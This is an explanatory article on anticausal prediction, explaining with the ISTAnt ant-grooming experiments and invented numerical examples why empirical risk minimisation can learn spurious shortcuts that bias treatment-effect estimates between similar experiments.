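# Spurious shortcuts in anticausal prediction: why empirical risk minimisation can fail between similar experiments

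## What is anticausal prediction, and what is a shortcut?

Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. Software that reads handwritten digits does this, since the writer's choice of digit produced the marks on the paper. So does software that works out from a satellite image whether a farmer burned a field. Scientists have begun to use trained models in the same way to extract experimental results from images and video, because labelling hours of footage by hand is slow and expensive. But a recording of an experiment shows the conditions under which the experimenters worked as well as the result, and a model that relies on those conditions can go wrong on a new experiment.

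For example, an experiment in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the type of particle on a garden ant affects how much grooming it receives. Ants of the species *Lasius neglectus* groom one another, using their mouthparts to pluck dust, dirt and infectious particles off a nestmate's body. The team filmed the ants in groups of three. In each group, they coated one ant, the focal ant, with one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random. The particles were about 5 micrometres across. The two nestmates each carried a dot of paint, one blue and one orange, so that observers could tell the ants apart. One camera filmed nine groups at a time, in small plastic containers on a three-by-three grid that the team had marked out in pen.

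Five of these batches gave 45 ten-minute videos. The team discarded one because a nestmate had got its leg stuck in its own paint dot. Of the remaining 44 videos, 24 showed the first particle type and 20 the second. Three observers, who did not know which group had received which particle, marked when each bout of grooming began and ended. At 30 frames a second, this gave 792,000 labelled frames. The dataset is called ISTAnt.

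The labelling is the part that a model might take over. A year later, a largely overlapping team tried to do this without training on any human labels from ISTAnt (Cadei, Demirel and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Lifting of Neural Representations*, published in revised form at NeurIPS as *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*). They filmed a second ant experiment, and one expert labelled two frames per second, recording whether a nestmate was grooming the focal ant. This experiment also yielded 44 usable half-hour videos, with 158,400 labelled frames. It closely resembled ISTAnt, but the lighting was harsher and less even, the containers had a higher rim that hid some of the ants near the wall, and a control group received no particles.

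The newer footage is the *training experiment*, the labelled one the model learns from. ISTAnt is the *target experiment*. The team applied the model to it as if it had no labels, and used the human labels only to check the answer.

### Which way the arrows point

Three quantities matter in both experiments. The *outcome*, Y, is what the scientists care about: 1 if a nestmate is grooming the focal ant at a given moment and 0 if not. The *measurement*, X, is the video frame. The *experimental settings*, Z, are the treatment (here the particle type) and the other conditions, such as batch, grid position, time of day and lighting. Cadei and colleagues (2025) connect the three with a set of equations:

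Z = n_Z

Y = f_Y(Z, n_Y)

X = f_X(Z, Y, n_X)

The n terms stand for chance and everything else that the model of the world leaves out. The equations can be drawn as a diagram with three arrows. One runs from settings to outcome, because the type of particle may change how much the nestmates groom. Another runs from outcome to measurement, because grooming ants stand close together with their heads down, which the camera records. The last runs directly from settings to measurement, because pen lines and lamps appear in the picture whatever the ants are doing.

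No arrow runs from measurement to outcome. Editing the video so that two ants appeared to touch would not have caused any extra grooming in the container. A model that predicts grooming from a frame therefore works against the arrow, from effect to cause. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Predicting grooming from the particle type and the lighting would follow the arrows, from cause to effect.

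The functions f_Y and f_X are the same for every experiment in the class, while the distributions of the n terms can vary. Even so, the link between a recorded setting and grooming can differ between experiments, because Z also includes settings that nobody recorded. If one of these changes, the link can change with it.

Economists have encountered the same structure. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, discuss a programme that pays farmers in India not to burn their fields. Satellites can photograph the fields cheaply, whereas surveyors would have to visit during the short window between harvest and tilling. They call the satellite image a "post-outcome" measurement because burning affects the image but not vice versa. They also found that half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes in general-interest economics journals from 2015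 to 2024 trained a predictor on one sample, used it to fill in the outcomes of another, and then compared the average predictions for treated and untreated units. This is almost the same as the ant procedure, except that the economists' labelled sample does not come from an experiment.

### From video frames to a treatment effect

What the biologists want in the end is a single number, the *average treatment effect* (ATE). It is the mean outcome if all units had received the treatment minus the mean outcome if none had:

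ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Here T is the treatment, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it rather than observes it. ISTAnt has no untreated group, so T = 1 and T = 0 stand for the two particle types. Nobody can coat the same ant with both particles at the same moment, but a *randomised experiment* makes this unnecessary. Treatments are assigned by chance, so the two sets of groups do not differ systematically beforehand, and the ATE equals the difference between the observed averages, E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]. If the nestmates groom in 30% of frames with one particle and in 20% with the other, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. For an unlabelled experiment, the model's predictions replace Y in that subtraction.

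The model has two parts, an encoder and a prediction head. Each ISTAnt frame has nearly 600,000 pixels (770 by 770), and a few dozen videos are too few to train a network on them from scratch. Both ant papers therefore start from an *encoder*, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images (Meta's DINOv2 is one of those tested). The encoder turns each frame into a much shorter list of numbers, called its representation. The *prediction head* is a small network that turns those numbers into a probability of grooming. In the 2025 experiments, the head had two hidden layers of 256 units each and was the only part trained on the ant labels. The encoder was not designed to detect grooming, and its representation can describe the pen lines as well as the ants.

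The usual way to train the head is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

ĝ = the g in G that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

G is the set of candidate models, n is the number of labelled frames, xᵢ and yᵢ are a frame and its label, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The formula does not include the settings Z. If one model predicts from the posture of the ants and another from the pen lines, and both have the same average loss, ERM ranks them equally.

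### Effect modifiers and confounders

The settings can matter to the outcome in more than one way. Suppose that the team had filmed half of its groups in dim light and half in bright light, split the two particles evenly within each half, and found the following shares of frames with grooming (the numbers are invented):

| Light | Particle A | Particle B | Effect of B over A | Both particles together |
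|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 35% |
| Bright | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 25% |

Lighting is an *effect modifier* here, which means that the size of the treatment's effect on the outcome varies with it. The ATE over all the groups is 20 points. In a new experiment with nine out of ten groups in bright light, it would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 points. Each figure is correct for its own mix of groups. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for clinicians, gives a similar example about smoking and gum disease. If smoking does the most damage in people with poor oral hygiene, a study of people who go to the dentist regularly will find a smaller effect than a study of the wider population would, even when the researchers properly account for confounding.

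A *confounder* influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out, so it can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the particles made no difference, and grooming occurred in 35% of frames in dim light and 25% in bright light. If the team had put nine out of ten particle-B groups in dim light and nine out of ten particle-A groups in bright light, the B groups would average 34% and the A groups 26%. A reader who ignored the lighting would wrongly attribute the 8-point difference to the particle. *Canine atopic dermatitis clinical trials*, a paper on veterinary trial design, gives an example with both a confounder and a variable that modifies the effect. Fleas confound a trial of a skin drug if dogs with fleas have more symptoms and are also more likely to get the drug. Breed modifies the effect if some breeds metabolise the drug differently.

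Random assignment removes the confounding because it makes treatment independent of the lighting. It does not remove effect modification or stop the lighting from predicting the outcome. In the table, 35% of frames from dim containers show grooming, compared with 25% of frames from bright ones, even though the experiment is perfectly randomised.

Cadei and colleagues (2025) speak of "confounding" in randomised experiments, which can mislead because they mean the relation between outcome and measurement. Lighting influences both the grooming and the picture, so it is a common cause of the two things the model has to connect, but it does not confound the comparison between particles.

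### When a cue becomes a shortcut

A *cue* is a visible trace of an experimental setting in the measurement. The pen lines are a cue to the grid position, and the brightness of the frame is a cue to the lighting. An effect modifier that the camera cannot see, such as the ants' age, may alter the grooming, but the model cannot detect it directly. The model can use any visible setting that is associated with more or less grooming, whether or not that setting changes the size of the treatment's effect.

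The treatment can also leave a cue. Cadei and colleagues (2025) imagine a treatment that leaves a visible drop of liquid on the ant. A model that learned to associate the drop with less grooming would carry the old treatment's effect into its predictions about a new treatment that looks similar. In the real ant experiments, the particle types used as treatments look the same on video, at least to the human eye.

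ERM can favour a lighting cue even when the images include the ants, because the focal ant is sometimes hidden. Suppose the container's rim hides it in some frames, and grooming is as common in those frames as in the table. On these frames, a model that ignores the light can do no better than predict 30% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that predicts 35% in dim light and 25% in bright light reduces this to 0.2075. The gain is tiny, but ERM minimises average loss on the training experiment, so it favours the second model, which is better there.

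Suppose that in an experiment with different particles, grooming happens to be more common in bright light (35%) than in dim light (25%). On its hidden frames, the model that ignores the light still has a loss of 0.21, but the loss of the model that uses the light rises to 0.2175. The second model's prediction rule is a *shortcut*, meaning that it relies on a cue whose link with the outcome need not hold in the target experiment.

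A model can use a cue without taking a shortcut. Lamps change the shadows, so a model may need to account for the lighting to tell a shadow from a second ant. This relies on the function f_X, which describes how light and ants together make an image and is the same in both experiments. The model takes a shortcut when it uses the lighting as evidence about how often ants groom.

People who label video do not usually have this problem. An observer judging whether one ant is grooming another ignores the pen lines, and the ISTAnt team hid the treatments from its observers so that expectations could not bias their judgement. An observer could also move from one ant experiment to the other without new instructions. The two sets of labels do differ in one detail. The expert on the newer footage counted a pause of up to a second as continued grooming, but the ISTAnt observers did not. Cadei and colleagues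 (2025) still treat the two experiments as *similar*, meaning roughly that the same picture implies the same outcome in both.

So a person could label both experiments by the same rule, and the model is trained on correct labels from one of them. Its estimate of the treatment effect in the other may still be wrong. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, since even within ISTAnt some models with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on grooming and non-grooming frames) above 95% gave effect estimates that were off by up to half the effect's size. More data may not fix the problem either. Cadei and colleagues (2025) argue that ERM can fail in this way on a randomised target experiment even after training on infinitely many labelled frames.

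## What changes when a model infers a cause from its effect?

A model that reads grooming from a video frame predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues examined in 2012 what this direction implies for learning, in the simplest possible setting. There is one cause C, one effect E and nothing else:

E = φ(C, N_E)

Here φ is a fixed function and N_E is noise, meaning everything besides C that affects E. The noise is independent of C, and no hidden factor influences both. Together, φ and the noise determine P(E|C), the probability of each effect given the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues call P(E|C) the mechanism.

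The main assumption is the *independence of mechanism and input*. This means that P(E|C), the distribution of the effect given the cause, contains no information about P(C), the distribution of the cause. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. For example, how grooming ants look on camera should not depend on how often they groom.

The reverse does not hold. P(C|E), the probability of each cause given the effect, combines the mechanism with P(C), so it generally changes when either of them does. This produces an asymmetry between two kinds of prediction. As before, X is the input to the model and Y is what it predicts:

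- In *causal prediction*, X is the cause, so P(Y|X) is the mechanism. It should survive a change in the inputs. A model fitted to limited data may still do badly on inputs that were rare in training.
- In anticausal prediction, X is the effect, so the stable part is P(X|Y). P(Y|X), which the model has to learn, changes with P(Y).

### An example with uniform noise

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with X = Y + N, where Y and N are independent and uniform, meaning that each is equally likely to take any value within its range. They give no numbers, but suppose Y lies between 0 and 1, and N between −0.25 and 0.25. Predicting the effect X from the cause Y is easy, since the average X for a given Y is Y.

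In the other direction, an observed x leaves only those values of Y that are within 0.25 of x and also between 0 and 1. The best guess is the midpoint of what remains:

- E[Y | X = x] = (x + 0.25)/2 if x is below 0.25
- E[Y | X = x] = x if x is between 0.25 and 0.75
- E[Y | X = x] = (x + 0.75)/2 if x is above 0.75

The two bends in the graph of this rule come from the limits on Y, not from the mechanism. If Y ranges only from 0 to 0.5 in a new experiment, the forward rule stays the same, but the best guess of Y at x = 0.5 drops from 0.5 to 0.375, because Y must now lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

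The bends appear only if the two ranges differ in width. Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu (2016), in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression*, use an example where both widths are 1, with N between −0.5 and 0.5. The best guess is then the straight line x/2 + 0.25. This line still differs from the inverse of the forward rule, which is x. At x = 1, the inverse gives 1 and the best guess is 0.75.

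Blöbaum and colleagues call the second answer biased and recommend fitting the forward relation and inverting it. In this example, however, the second answer has half the average squared error of the inverse (1/24 against 1/12) because it uses P(Y). The inverse doesn't use P(Y), so its error stays at 1/12 however Y is distributed.

They also compared the errors in the two directions more generally. They assumed that E = φ(C) + N, that φ always increases, that C runs from 0 to 1, and that the slope of φ is unrelated to the distribution of C. If φ itself predicts the effect, the expected squared error is Var(N), the variance of the noise. If the inverse of φ predicts the cause, the error for small noise is approximately

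Var(N) × ∫ (1/φ′(c))² p(c) dc

where φ′ is the slope of φ and p(c) is the density of the cause. Where φ is nearly flat, a little noise in the effect leads to a large error in the inferred cause. If φ rises by no more than 1 over its range, the integral is at least 1, so the anticausal error is at least as large as the causal one.

To test this, Blöbaum and colleagues took 92 real pairs of a cause and an effect, fitted a curve from cause to effect, and inverted it. The causal error was smaller in 88 of the 92. They had left out three more pairs in which the causal error was smaller by an extreme margin. But the theorem does not show that ERM makes larger errors in anticausal problems, because it compares the true function with its inverse, whereas ERM looks for the predictor with the lowest loss.

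### Correcting for a change in how common the outcome is

Suppose a detector records only whether two ants' heads are touching in each video frame. They touch in 90% of grooming frames and 10% of other frames (the numbers are invented). If the ants groom in half of the training frames, a training frame with touching heads shows grooming with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If they groom in 20% of the target frames, the probability for a target frame with touching heads is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%.

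ERM would learn the 90% from the training experiment, along with a 10% chance of grooming when the heads are apart. Its average prediction in the target experiment would be 31%, although the ants groom in only 20% of the frames.

Statisticians call P(Y) the prior, so this is a *prior shift*. The correction that Schölkopf and colleagues describe keeps P(X|Y) from the training experiment and puts the new prior, P′(Y), into Bayes' rule:

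P′(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P′(Y) / Σ_y P(X|y) P′(y)

With a prior of 20%, this gives the correct 69%. Nobody knows the prior in an unlabelled experiment, but it is sometimes possible to estimate it from the unlabelled frames. If the ants groom in a share p of the frames, their heads touch in a share 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). If a detector finds touching heads in 26% of the target frames, then p = 20%. This works whenever different distributions of Y lead to different distributions of X.

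The correction is also valid only if P(X|Y) has stayed the same. Suppose the ants still groom in half of the target frames, but a higher rim hides some of them, so their heads visibly touch in only 42% of grooming frames. The detector again finds touching heads in 26% of all frames (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.1). The correction would put grooming at 20% of frames, when the true figure is 50%. Schölkopf and colleagues offer "rough ideas" for telling the two kinds of change apart, but these rely on extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of the noise.

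Prior shift also means that there is generally no single predictor that is best in every domain. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) makes this point about anticausal problems with data from several domains, such as different hospitals.

The prior would not matter, however, if heads touched in every grooming frame and in no others, because touching heads would then always mean grooming. Cadei and colleagues require similar experiments to have the same P(Y|X). A shared labelling rule is a good reason to expect this for frames that clearly show what the ants are doing. For ambiguous frames, a change in how often the ants groom will usually change P(Y|X), even if the labelling instructions stay the same.

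### The evidence from unlabelled data

The empirical part of the 2012 paper is about *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model trains on labelled examples and additional unlabelled inputs. Unlabelled inputs give information about P(X). If X is the cause, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so the extra inputs should be useless. If X is the effect, they may help. For example, images of handwritten sevens may form a cluster that is visible without labels.

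Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems about this and ran no new experiments. They took results from three earlier studies and sorted the datasets by their own judgement of which variables cause which:

- One study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with ordinary ones on eight datasets. The unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets, but not significantly on the single causal one.
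- Another tested self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data, on 26 datasets. It helped on several anticausal or confounded datasets, but not significantly on the three causal ones.
- The last covered 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven that the team judged anticausal (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

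These results fit the hypothesis but are not strong evidence for it. The first two collections have only four causal datasets between them. In the third, the lack of a significant improvement on nine datasets does not show that there was no improvement. The team described the analysis as preliminary.

### Why two variables are not enough for a shortcut

Cadei and colleagues cite the 2012 paper for the "spurious shortcuts" that appear in anticausal prediction, but that paper never discusses shortcuts, and its model excludes them. The model has only two variables and independent noise, so the picture carries information about grooming only because grooming affected it. Pen lines can become a cue only if a third variable, such as grid position, is visible in the picture and associated with grooming.

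Schölkopf and colleagues don't analyse how a model would come to rely on a common cause, but a few passages come close. They mention that the number of storks can help to predict the birth rate, although adding storks would not produce more babies. They also note that a 2009 survey by Storkey covered datasets that differ in a common cause of C and E, as two ant experiments with different lamps might. When they sort the earlier results, they put confounded datasets in the same category as anticausal ones.

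The paper does explain why P(Y|X) is fragile, a problem that can occur without any shortcut. In the example with touching heads, the model used only the ants' behaviour, and its predictions were still wrong after the prior changed.

### Using a model of the causal direction

The 2012 paper recommends learning P(X|Y) first and then using Bayes' rule to obtain P(Y|X). *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) extends this idea to inputs unlike any in the training data. It argues that natural laws tend to be continuous and to apply to all inputs, so a model of the causal direction has some hope of extrapolating. The inverse of a simple function can be much harder to work with. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but ordinary computers have no known fast method for recovering them from the product.

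One proposal is to use both directions, with an anticausal model to generate possible causes and a causal model to check whether each would produce the observed effect. To recognise a cat in a photograph, for example, a program could render three-dimensional objects from different angles until one matched the picture. If the causal model is known and deterministic, and the number of possible causes is finite, searching all of them will either find one that fits or show that none does.

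Kilbertus and colleagues' conclusion that this procedure "cannot be fooled" is too strong, because two different causes can produce the same picture. If the rim hides the ants, the frame may look the same whether or not they are grooming, and the search would return whichever explanation it found first.

They also ran no experiments and relied on examples from earlier work. Physicists, for instance, estimate the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating the gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of possible values and comparing them with the recorded signal. This works because physicists can calculate the waves accurately. Doing the same for the ants would require a model that could render the lamps and pen lines along with the ants.

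A model can also learn P(X|Y) from data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative models to produce images or text of a given class. To classify a new example, they chose the class under which the model rated that example as most likely. They don't discuss the direction of causation, but this is essentially the approach that Schölkopf and colleagues had recommended. They compared it with ERM and with three methods designed to counter spurious features. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the worst-performing group, on data from a new source, or on both combined:

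| Benchmark | Task | ERM | Best of the three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, with misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair, with few blond men in the data | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other years and regions | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
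| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative models did best on all five, but the independence of mechanism and input does not explain why. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, a model of P(X|Y) will learn to generate water behind them, so it includes the misleading association too. With unlimited data and perfect training, both approaches would arrive at the same P(Y|X).

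Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the training process. An ordinary classifier has little left to learn once it can classify most examples correctly from the background, whereas a generative model still has to learn what the birds look like. The generative model's advantage disappeared in a simulation when they made the genuine feature much noisier. On CivilComments, its accuracy on ordinary test data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. Li and colleagues also say that classifying new examples currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially with image generators.

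### Looking for causes instead

Cadei and colleagues also cite Peters and colleagues (2016) on shortcuts, which introduced *invariant causal prediction*, a method for finding the causes of Y among a set of candidate variables. The method looks for variables whose relationship with Y is the same across data from several environments. The idea is that the probability of Y given all its direct causes should stay the same unless something intervenes on Y itself, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes.

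The ant problem is different because no pixel causes grooming, so a search for causes within the frame should find nothing. A search among the experimental settings might find the particle type and the lighting, which the model should not treat as evidence of grooming. Cadei and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that they may have only one training environment.

For anticausal problems, *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) proposes a different kind of invariance. The aim is a predictor whose output would be the same if the settings had been different but everything else had not. If P(Y) is the same in every domain, the most accurate predictor of this kind in one domain is also the most accurate of its kind in the others. (Invariant risk minimisation, another descendant of the 2016 work, looks for stable representations instead of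 stable variables.)

### Tasks that mix both directions

Many prediction tasks are partly causal and partly anticausal. A doctor may diagnose a disease from both its risk factors and its symptoms. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The model is then applied to patients with different skin tones, which changes how one of the symptoms appears. A model that uses only the causes remains valid for these patients. Adding the unaffected symptom keeps it valid and may well make it more accurate.

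It is hard to know which symptom is unaffected. A few labelled cases from the new population can help, but Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that their usefulness depends on how much the candidate models differ in error. Halving that difference roughly doubles the number of labels needed to choose the better model reliably.

Even when nothing changes between training and testing, the best predictor of Y generally uses both its causes and its effects. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of variables that contains all the available information about Y in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*. Under standard assumptions, this set consists of the causes of Y, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. In the ant diagram, it would include the frame and the settings. A model that uses the lighting to help predict grooming may therefore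 be making the best use of the training data.

The most extensive test on real data is Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. In one task, predicting diabetes, education is a possible cause and high blood pressure a possible effect. For each task, they compared models that used all the available variables with models that used only the likely causes. The models that used all the variables were more accurate in every task, both on the original population and on a new one.

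Five of the tasks included clear effects of the outcome. Adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks, but models that used only the effects did extremely badly on that population in two of them. Invariant causal prediction was tried on six tasks and identified causes in only one.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory. Its guarantee concerns the worst case when the inputs can change by any amount, and real populations may differ much less. *CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new variables. Under artificial shifts, methods based on correlations lost about three to four times as much performance as this method did. But those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms unchanged, which should favour such a method. On real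 data from other US states and a later year, the method kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance.

A model can also mix the two directions when it predicts from a video frame, if it uses the lighting along with the ants' posture. Predicting grooming from lighting is causal prediction, which should be the more stable kind. It becomes unstable when the same cue stands for different things in the two experiments. For example, the pen lines may mark the same grid position in both, while the ants at that position receive a different treatment.

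## Why can a similar experiment defeat a model trained on unlimited data?

Suppose the same visible cue goes with one treatment in the training experiment and with another in the target experiment. Whether this misleads a model with unlimited training data depends on what the two experiments have in common. Cadei and colleagues call two experiments *similar* if

P(Y | X = x) = P′(Y | X = x) for every x in supp(X) ∩ supp(X′)

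P describes the training experiment and P′ the target experiment. The *support* of X, written supp(X), is the set of measurements that can occur. For the ants, any frame that could occur in both experiments must be equally likely to show grooming in each.

The definition allows the ants to groom more often in one experiment than in the other and the treatments to have different effects. It also places no condition on frames that can occur in only one of the experiments.

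The first version of the paper made the stronger assumption that one fixed rule recovers the outcome from the measurement without error in every experiment. The published definition does not require this, so it also covers frames that leave some doubt about what the ants are doing.

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano make what they call the opposite assumption in their work on satellite images. In the notation used here, they hold fixed P(X|Y,Z), the distribution of the measurement given the outcome and the settings. A burned field should look the same in satellite images from both samples, but a payment to farmers may prevent more burning in one sample than in the other. Rambachan and colleagues consider the assumption most plausible when the same satellite takes both sets of images and the season, soil and land use are similar.

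Two experiments can meet one condition and not the other. An observer can label both ant experiments by the same rule, but the lamps and rim height differ between them, so grooming looks different on camera unless Z includes the lamps and the rim.

### Why the best predictor uses the cue

Suppose a frame gives the model two pieces of information. One is a *signal*, S, such as whether the ants' heads are touching. The other is a cue that reveals the setting Z, such as a drop of liquid that marks the treated ants. Suppose also that the signal is independent of the setting given the outcome, so the treatment affects how often heads touch only by changing how often the ants groom. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of grooming:

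P(Y=1 | s, z) / P(Y=0 | s, z) = [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1 | z) / P(Y=0 | z)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of Y given s and z = log-likelihood ratio of s + log-odds of Y given z

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the signal is in grooming frames than in other frames, and it depends on what grooming looks like. The log-odds of Y given z are the shortcut, and they depend only on how often ants groomed under that setting in the training experiment.

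With squared error or log loss, the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, which has the lowest possible expected loss, is this P(Y|s,z). A sufficiently flexible model trained by ERM approaches it as the training data grow, so more data from the same experiment make the model's estimate of the shortcut more precise.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The signal is right 80% of the time, so heads touch in 80% of grooming frames and 20% of other frames. Half of the training groups are treated. The treated ants groom in 10% of frames and the control ants in 50%. For a treated ant with touching heads, the odds of grooming are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13. The best predictions are:

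| Group | Share of training frames with grooming | Prediction if heads touch | Prediction if heads are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| Control | 50% | 80% | 20% |

In the training experiment, these predictions average 10% for treated ants and 50% for control ants, so they give the correct effect of −0.40. Their average squared error is 0.117, compared with 0.143 for the best model that ignores the drop.

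Now suppose the target experiment tests a different treatment that leaves the same drop but has no effect on grooming, so both groups groom in 50% of frames. Heads touch in half of the frames in each group. The predictions average 50% for the control ants and 16.7% for the treated ants, halfway between 30.8% and 2.7%. The estimated effect is therefore about −0.33, although the true effect is 0. The model is also less accurate than the one that ignores the drop, with an error of 0.228 against 0.180.

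The overall prior shift, from 30% grooming in training to 50% in this target experiment, doesn't cause the false effect. If both groups groomed in 30% of target frames, the predictions would average 13.4% and 42.8%, and the estimated effect would still be −0.29.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study this kind of change in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. P(Y) and the causal relationships stay the same, but the link between Y and Z varies. In their work, that link comes from a common cause or from how the data were selected, not from a treatment effect, but a model can exploit it in the same way. For example, a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review's text may use the genre as evidence if one genre has higher ratings in the training data.

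One test of this used Amazon reviews and BERT, a language model. In the anticausal task, the model had to predict from a review whether the product had the tag "Clothing". The reviews were selected so that their sentiment, positive or negative, was associated with the tag, and this association was then varied in the test data. The accuracy of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply as the association reversed.

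### Why the example does not involve similar experiments

In the ant example, a frame with a drop and touching heads has a 30.8% chance of showing grooming in the training experiment and an 80% chance in the target experiment. Such frames occur in both, so P(Y|X) has changed, and the experiments are not similar.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that P(X|Y,Z) is the same in both experiments, that the measurement reveals the settings, and that every signal can occur both with and without grooming. Then the likelihood ratio for a given signal s and setting z is the same finite number in both. If the experiments are similar, the log-odds of Y given s and z are also the same. Subtracting the log of the likelihood ratio leaves the log-odds of Y given z, so P(Y|Z) must be the same for every setting that occurs in both experiments. A new treatment that leaves the same drop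 would have to produce the same amount of grooming as the old one.

The average treatment effect could still differ between the experiments if they had a different mix of settings, such as more containers in bright light. But the model would still estimate the effect correctly, since its predictions would be right on average within each setting.

If P(X|Y,Z) can change, P(Y|X) can stay constant over a slightly wider range of grooming rates. The share of treated frames with grooming must then be a weighted average of 2.7% and 30.8%, so it cannot reach 50%. It could be 20%, but only if heads touched in 95% of the grooming frames and 53% of the others. There is no reason to expect the camera or the ants to change in the exact way needed to keep P(Y|X) constant.

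The log-odds formula therefore explains how a shortcut can mislead a model between experiments that share P(X|Y,Z), but it doesn't cover experiments that are similar in the sense of Cadei and colleagues.

### When the treatment leaves no cue

The argument above also requires visible settings, but in the real ant experiments, the particle types look the same on video. Suppose there is no drop, and the model can use only whether the heads touch. In the same training experiment as before, the ants groom in 30% of all frames, and the best predicted probabilities of grooming are 63.2% if the heads touch and 9.7% if they do not.

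Suppose the new treatment increases grooming, so that treated ants groom in 50% of target frames and control ants in 10%. The overall share is still 30%, and P(Y|X) is the same as in training. The experiments are similar, even though the effects are opposite. Heads touch in 50% of treated frames and 26% of control frames, so the model's estimated effect is 0.24 × (0.632 − 0.097) = +0.13, while the true effect is +0.40.

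Rambachan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for binary outcomes. They assume that the treatment affects the measurement only through the outcome, that P(X|Y) is the same in both samples, and that the measurement imperfectly predicts the outcome. The difference between the average predictions in the two arms is then κτ, where τ is the true effect and κ is at least 0 but less than 1. In the ant example, κ is 0.32, the share of the variance in grooming that the signal explains.

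This happens even if researchers assign units to the two samples at random, so that the samples differ only by chance. Unlimited data and a practically identical experiment are therefore not enough when the outcome is noisy and the treatment is invisible. The estimate shrinks towards zero because the predictions for ambiguous frames draw on the average of both groups. This is different from a shortcut, which can produce an effect where there is none.

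Using the stable P(X|Y) directly avoids the problem. In the simplest case, Rambachan and colleagues' formula divides the treatment's effect on the signal by the difference the outcome makes to it. For the ants, this gives (0.50 − 0.26)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40, the correct answer.

### When the measurement determines the outcome

If heads touch in every grooming frame and in no others, grooming is a *recoverable outcome*, meaning that the measurement determines it. P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1, so the two experiments can be similar even if one treatment suppresses grooming and the other encourages it.

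Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, say that most datasets with human labels are like this. When people label a handwritten digit, they look at its shape and ignore its colour, so the shape contains all the information about the label. They mention blurred objects as a rare exception, because people may label them from the background. Frames in which the rim hides the ants could be another exception.

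When the outcome is recoverable, ERM has a good chance of finding the right rule. If treated ants groom in 10% of training frames, a model that predicts no grooming whenever it detects a drop will be wrong on those frames, while a model that relies on the ants' heads will make no errors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, any predictor with the lowest loss must be right on essentially every frame that can occur in training. If every target frame could also have occurred in training, it will be right on the target experiment too.

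### When some frames never occur in training

Suppose instead that the treated ants never groom in the training experiment. There are four possible kinds of frame, but the model sees only three of them during training. The table compares two rules, one that uses only the ants' heads and one that predicts no grooming whenever there is a drop:

| Frame | Occurs in training? | Rule based on heads | Rule that also uses the drop |
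|---|---|---|---|
| Control, grooming | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Control, not grooming | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Treated, not grooming | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Treated, grooming | Never | 1 | 0 |

Both rules have zero training loss. If both groups groom in half of the target frames, the rule based on heads gives the correct effect of 0, but the rule that also uses the drop gives −0.5. Many other rules also have zero training loss. One that assigns probability q to treated frames with grooming gives an effect of 0.5q − 0.5, so a rule with zero training loss can give any effect from −0.5 to 0.

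The two experiments are still similar. Treated ants that groom appear only in the target experiment, so the definition puts no condition on those frames. A person who labels by looking at the ants could easily label these frames.

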